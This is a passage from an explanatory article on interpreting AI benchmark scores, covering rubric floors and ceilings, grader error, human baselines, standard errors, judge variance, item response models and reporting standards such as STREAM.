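Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a model can score below the guessing rate if it writes answers in the wrong format, because those answers earn no points.

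A rubric has no guessing rate, but general advice that suits almost any question can still earn points. An evaluator could measure how many by submitting the same generic answer to every question and grading it. A published score of 0 isn't a reliable floor either, because it may be a negative average clipped to zero. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues list 0.0 on HealthBench Hard for Apertus-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose average was below zero before clipping.

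The *ceiling* is the highest score a faultless answer could get. When the score is accuracy, mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43 percent for the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. If a model can't get credit on the faulty problems, the highest possible score is 57 percent, and a raw score of 40 percent is about 70 percent of what was achievable.

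The highest achievable rubric score is harder to determine, because criteria can conflict or require things that a good answer would leave out. The scoring method can also lower this ceiling. Meta's GIM benchmark multiplies each mark by the grader's confidence, so a faultless answer graded with an average confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9. Patel and colleagues report that the strongest model scored exactly 1.0 on about 39 percent of the problems, a figure that depends on the grader's confidence as well as the model's ability. Grading the best answers experts can write would give a rough estimate of the ceiling.

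*Grader error* moves both ends of the scale. An answer that meets no criteria scores F, the false credit rate, instead of 0, and a perfect answer scores 1 − M, where M is the missed credit rate, instead of 1. A program that compares answer letters makes hardly any such errors. Wang and colleagues expect imprecise grading to limit even a perfect model's score more on their research problems than on the olympiad ones, which they call a lower "noise ceiling".

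If a model's accuracy is 0.5, it has an even chance of getting a similar new question right. We can't infer that probability from a rubric score of 0.5, because every answer might earn half the points, or half the answers might be perfect and the rest score zero.

### What human scores reveal

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations. Inspect Evals lists their scores:

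| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with models from September 2024 | 0.31 |
| Physicians with models from April 2025 | 0.48 |
| The April 2025 models alone | 0.49 |

An answer can be entirely correct and still get a low HealthBench score because it leaves out things the rubric rewards. In the insulin example, a reply that only explains why the woman needs insulin is entirely correct but scores 5/22, or 0.23. Omissions probably also explain why physicians scored only 0.13, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.16 in OpenAI's test, since 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness. It is much less plausible that the physicians were wrong 87 percent of the time and are worse doctors than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

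The last two rows show that physicians who had the April 2025 models' answers didn't improve the answers' rubric scores. The physicians may have had nothing to add, or they may have made corrections and cuts that earned no points under any criterion.

Physicians scored 0.437 on HealthBench Professional, more than three times the physician score on the original HealthBench, although the Professional benchmark was built to be difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians had unlimited time and internet access, and that the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, the physicians' working conditions and their rubrics. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per conversation, while the original has about ten. Neither score measures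 how good doctors are in general.

Comparing with human scores is still the best way to give a scale meaning. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives expert baselines of 48 percent on its private chemistry questions and 38 percent on its biology questions. A model that scores 50 percent on both is therefore slightly above the experts in chemistry and well above them in biology, although it would seem to be failing without those baselines.

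The value of such an anchor depends on the experts who set it. AISI's experts had PhDs or equivalent professional experience, but its example of equivalent experience is four or more years in biosecurity policy, which is quite different from laboratory work. In the post, AISI doesn't state how many experts took part, and it gives the average for biology PhD holders as 40 to 50 percent in the text but 38 percent in the chart caption. AISI stresses that beating experts on questions doesn't mean a model can support laboratory work as well as they can.

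### Stronger and weaker comparisons

How much a difference between two scores means depends mostly on what they have in common.

| Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same grader | Which model scores higher, and by how much | The grader may favour one model's style |
| Same questions, different graders | The order of models that are far apart | One grader may be more lenient |
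| Different rubrics | Whether each model beats a similar human baseline | Points and difficulty differ |
| Rubric score against accuracy | Whether models rank in the same order on both | The numbers average different things |

When two models answer the same questions and the same grader scores them, most problems with floors, ceilings and strictness affect both models. A lead of 0.05 then at least means that one model earned more of the available points from that grader. If the graders differ, the lead could come entirely from one grader being more lenient.

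The difference between two scores is not meaningful when they come from different rubrics. The physicians' two results differ by about 0.31, which does not show that they became better doctors. It is safer to compare each model with people who took the same test under similar conditions.

The weakest comparison is between a rubric score and accuracy. A model that scores 0.60 on HealthBench and 0.92 on GPQA isn't necessarily worse at medicine than at science. Comparing the ranks of many models on the two benchmarks can still be informative. If a model ranks first on GPQA and tenth on HealthBench, it probably has a specific weakness, or its answers are unusually short.

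A more direct method is to have experts mark a sample of the rubric-graded answers as right or wrong. This shows how accuracy relates to the rubric score on the same answers. The method works only where experts can agree on what makes a whole answer right.

### Standard errors of fractional scores

A benchmark contains a sample of the questions it could have included, so a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measures this variation by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

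For accuracy, the standard error can be calculated from the average u alone, using the binomial formula √(u(1 − u) ÷ n). People sometimes apply this formula to rubric scores too, which usually makes the interval too wide. Miller found the same mistake in Meta's Llama 3 report, which applied the formula to other scores that can be fractions.

The square of a number between 0 and 1 is never larger than the number, so if scores in that range have an average of u, the average of their squares can't exceed u. The variance is the average of the squares minus u², so it can't exceed u − u², or u(1 − u). The variance reaches this limit only if every score is 0 or 1.

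Suppose 100 questions have an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.24 ÷ 100) = 0.049, but the correct value is 0.25 ÷ 10 = 0.025. The 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way instead of 10. Similarly, in Inspect Evals' result for 250 HealthBench questions, o3 scored 0.505 with a standard error of 0.021, where the binomial formula would give 0.032.

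When scores can be negative, the binomial formula can underestimate the standard error. If half of the answers score 1 and half score −0.45, the average is 0.275. The standard error for 100 questions is then 0.073, but the binomial formula gives 0.045. Calculating the standard deviation from the actual scores is always safer.

Counting criteria instead of questions makes the confidence interval too narrow, because criteria for the same answer tend to succeed or fail together. If each of the 100 questions has ten equally weighted criteria, treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would give a standard error of only √(0.24 ÷ 1,000) = 0.015.

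Questions can also come in groups. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 when treating all questions as independent. The same correction applies to rubric benchmarks that ask several questions about one document or case, such as the business-school benchmark with 615 questions from 238 cases.

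When two models answer the same questions, the best method is to subtract their scores question by question and calculate the standard error of the differences. This removes much of the score variation caused by question difficulty. If both models have a standard error of 0.025 and their question scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.025, compared with 0.035 if the correlation is ignored. A lead of 0.06 is then statistically clear, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.11. Without pairing, the interval would include zero. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

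### Errors that more questions cannot reduce

None of these formulas includes the choice of grader. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences in graders' average strictness accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in the benchmark score. This matters greatly when two papers use different graders, but much less when one grader marks both models, because most of its strictness cancels out.

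What doesn't cancel is a grader's preference for particular models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it by having nine graders mark answers from 42 systems, which were 14 models with three different prompts each. The graders gave every answer a single mark from 0 to 5. Leaving out smaller terms, the error variance of a system's average is

(variation across questions) ÷ (number of questions) + (variation in graders' preferences) ÷ (number of graders).

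Adding questions reduces the sampling error in a comparison of two models, but not the error from the grader's preferences. Suppose the paired standard error is 0.025 with 100 questions, and a grader's preferences shift each model's score with a standard deviation of 0.02. These preferences contribute a standard error of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028 to the difference between the models, so the total is √(0.025² + 0.028²) = 0.038. With 10,000 questions, the total would still be 0.028. Averaging four graders with independent preferences would halve the contribution from preferences to 0.014.

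In Anand's data, the smallest difference that a single grader could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale, depending on the question set. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was smaller, at 0.28 points. However, the panel included a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one, and the problem was much less severe with six current graders. With a single grader and enough questions, reliability could then exceed 0.8, a conventional standard, on three of the four question sets, and reach 0.798 on the fourth, MT-Bench.

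A detailed rubric may reduce the problem further. Anand used one generic rubric for all questions. Switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, which include reference answers and a 1–10 scale, cut the number of graders needed to meet that standard from 18 to 3. Anand didn't test checklists written for each question, so it is uncertain how much they would help.

Other studies find that the usual margins of error are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60 percent too small, so the true errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over several graders reduced the variance more than any other single change.

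Even a correct standard error doesn't account for a bias that all the graders share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether instructions to write plainly improve an AI system's answers. On 60 practice sessions, the plain version scores 0.08 points lower out of 25, with an interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98, which looks like a tie. But the grader rewards length, and plain writing is shorter. The interval shows only how precisely the student measured the difference in the grader's scores. Only a sample marked by people can show how far those scores are from human ones.

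### Averaging both kinds of number

Indexes of AI progress often combine many benchmarks, some scored by accuracy and some by points. A simple average treats one point on each benchmark as equally valuable. If two models take a four-option test and a rubric test, for example, the result can depend on whether the four-option scores were corrected for guessing.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
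| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Rubric score | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Simple average | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy corrected for guessing | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Average after the correction | 0.633 | 0.627 |

The correction moves model A ahead of model B. The benchmark with the wider spread of scores also has more influence on the ranking. If all models score between 0.85 and 0.90 on one benchmark and between 0.2 and 0.6 on another, the ranking depends mostly on the second.

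An average of rubric scores and accuracy scores can be used to rank models roughly if every model has taken every test, the floors are comparable, and reasonable changes to the weights don't affect the order. GIM, for example, combines 528 problems graded by rubric with 292 that have an exact answer, and the plain average of all the scores correlates at about 0.99 with the more elaborate ability scale that Patel and colleagues prefer. But the average has no simple meaning, because it is neither a share of correct answers nor a share of points.

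### What item response models add

Item response models come from educational testing, where students often take different exams. They estimate each test-taker's ability together with each question's difficulty. For GIM, Patel and colleagues first convert a score p between 0 and 1 into y = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), after moving p slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithm exists. They then fit

y = a(θ − b) + γ + random error,

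where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates strong from weak models, and γ is the grader's leniency.

One practical advantage of this over an average is that the γ term removes overall differences in strictness between graders. GIM's five graders differed by up to 8.2 percentage points in how generously they marked. After the adjustment, no model's rank under any single grader differed by more than three places from its rank under all five.

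The item response model's other advantage is that it can compare language models that haven't all answered the same problems. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer 2.3 percent of the time, which put its average below that of the next lower setting. The item response model ignores the missing answers and ranks the highest setting above the next lower one. Ignoring them is fair if the failures came from an unreliable connection, but not if GPT-5.4 ran out of time because it couldn't solve the problem. *InclusionMed* instead counts timeouts as failures.

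GIM's 95 percent intervals for ability leave out a larger source of error, the choice of grader. The intervals are about ±0.05 on a scale where the models span roughly 3 units, but using one grader instead of all five changes a model's estimated ability by about 0.13 on average. All five graders are also language models, and the γ terms only show how lenient each one is compared with the others.

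The formula also treats rubric and exact-answer problems differently. Raising a rubric score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to y, while going from wrong to right on an exact-answer problem can add almost 14. The slope a adjusts for this, but problems with steeper slopes then count for more in the ability estimate. An item response model therefore estimates how rubric points and correct answers each relate to a common ability, but doesn't make them equivalent.

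Human results on this scale need similar care. The benchmark's 15 best participants, who could use AI tools, reached an ability of 1.73, compared with 1.63 for the best model and 0.13 for the average participant. But the researchers chose those 15 by their results on the same test, and each had answered only about 15 problems. Some were probably lucky, so the group would likely score lower on new problems.

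The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. The scale is fixed by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks of the same difficulty show why raw scores can't replace it:

| Capability | WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) | ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) |
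|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same improvement in capability adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's statistical model can therefore roughly convert gains on one benchmark into gains on another, and it could do the same for a rubric benchmark if enough of the same language models were tested on it. Epoch AI also assumes that random variation shrinks as the expected score nears 0 or 1, for much the same reason that u(1 − u) does.

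For its index, Epoch AI requires scores from 0 to 1 and rescales them so that the score expected from guessing becomes 0 and the known ceiling becomes 1. HealthBench isn't among the index's 59 benchmarks. Adding it would require deciding how to handle scores below zero and what its real ceiling is.

Using a single capability number also means assuming that models which do better on one benchmark do better on others. This is roughly true, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. A model trained on rubrics could similarly do much better on rubric benchmarks than its other results predict, and a single number would not show this.

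The assumption that a single ability explains all scores fails badly for people. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore uses four abilities instead of one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that an index also loses the meaning of the scores that go into it. A capability of 150 means only "about as capable as GPT-5".

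### What to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it with advice from 23 experts, and most of it applies to any rubric benchmark. Among other things, a report should state:

- how many questions the model answered, and how the developers chose them if they used only part of a test;
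- the form of the answers and any unusual scoring, such as weights;
- who wrote the rubrics and who checked them;
- the grader model, an example of its prompt, how many gradings were combined, and how well they agreed with experts;
- the average score with a margin of error, and the number of runs;
- how many people set the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their own margin of error, and any way in which their test differed from the model's;
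- which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the developers decided this before the test.

The last item is especially useful for rubric scores because developers must explain what a middling score means. Anyone comparing a rubric score with accuracy should also publish the scores that an empty answer, a generic answer and a good expert answer would get, so readers can see the usable range. Publishing scores for each question lets others calculate paired differences.

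McCaslin and colleagues warn that the label "accuracy" may not convey enough, in which case developers should state the exact condition for a correct answer. Yet their own sample report gives one point for each correctly described step of a laboratory protocol and calls the result "accuracy across questions", weighted by the number of steps. This score is a share of points, so a protocol with nine correct steps out of ten would get 90 percent even if the missing step made it useless.

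Reports often omit basic details about the evaluation. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, only 17 to 20 percent stated whether the evaluation was run more than once, and 46 to 67 percent gave any measure of uncertainty.

STREAM is itself a rubric with 28 criteria, each worth 1 point if a report satisfies it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. A high score means that the report gives readers most of the information they need to judge an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues make clear that the evaluation could still be badly flawed.
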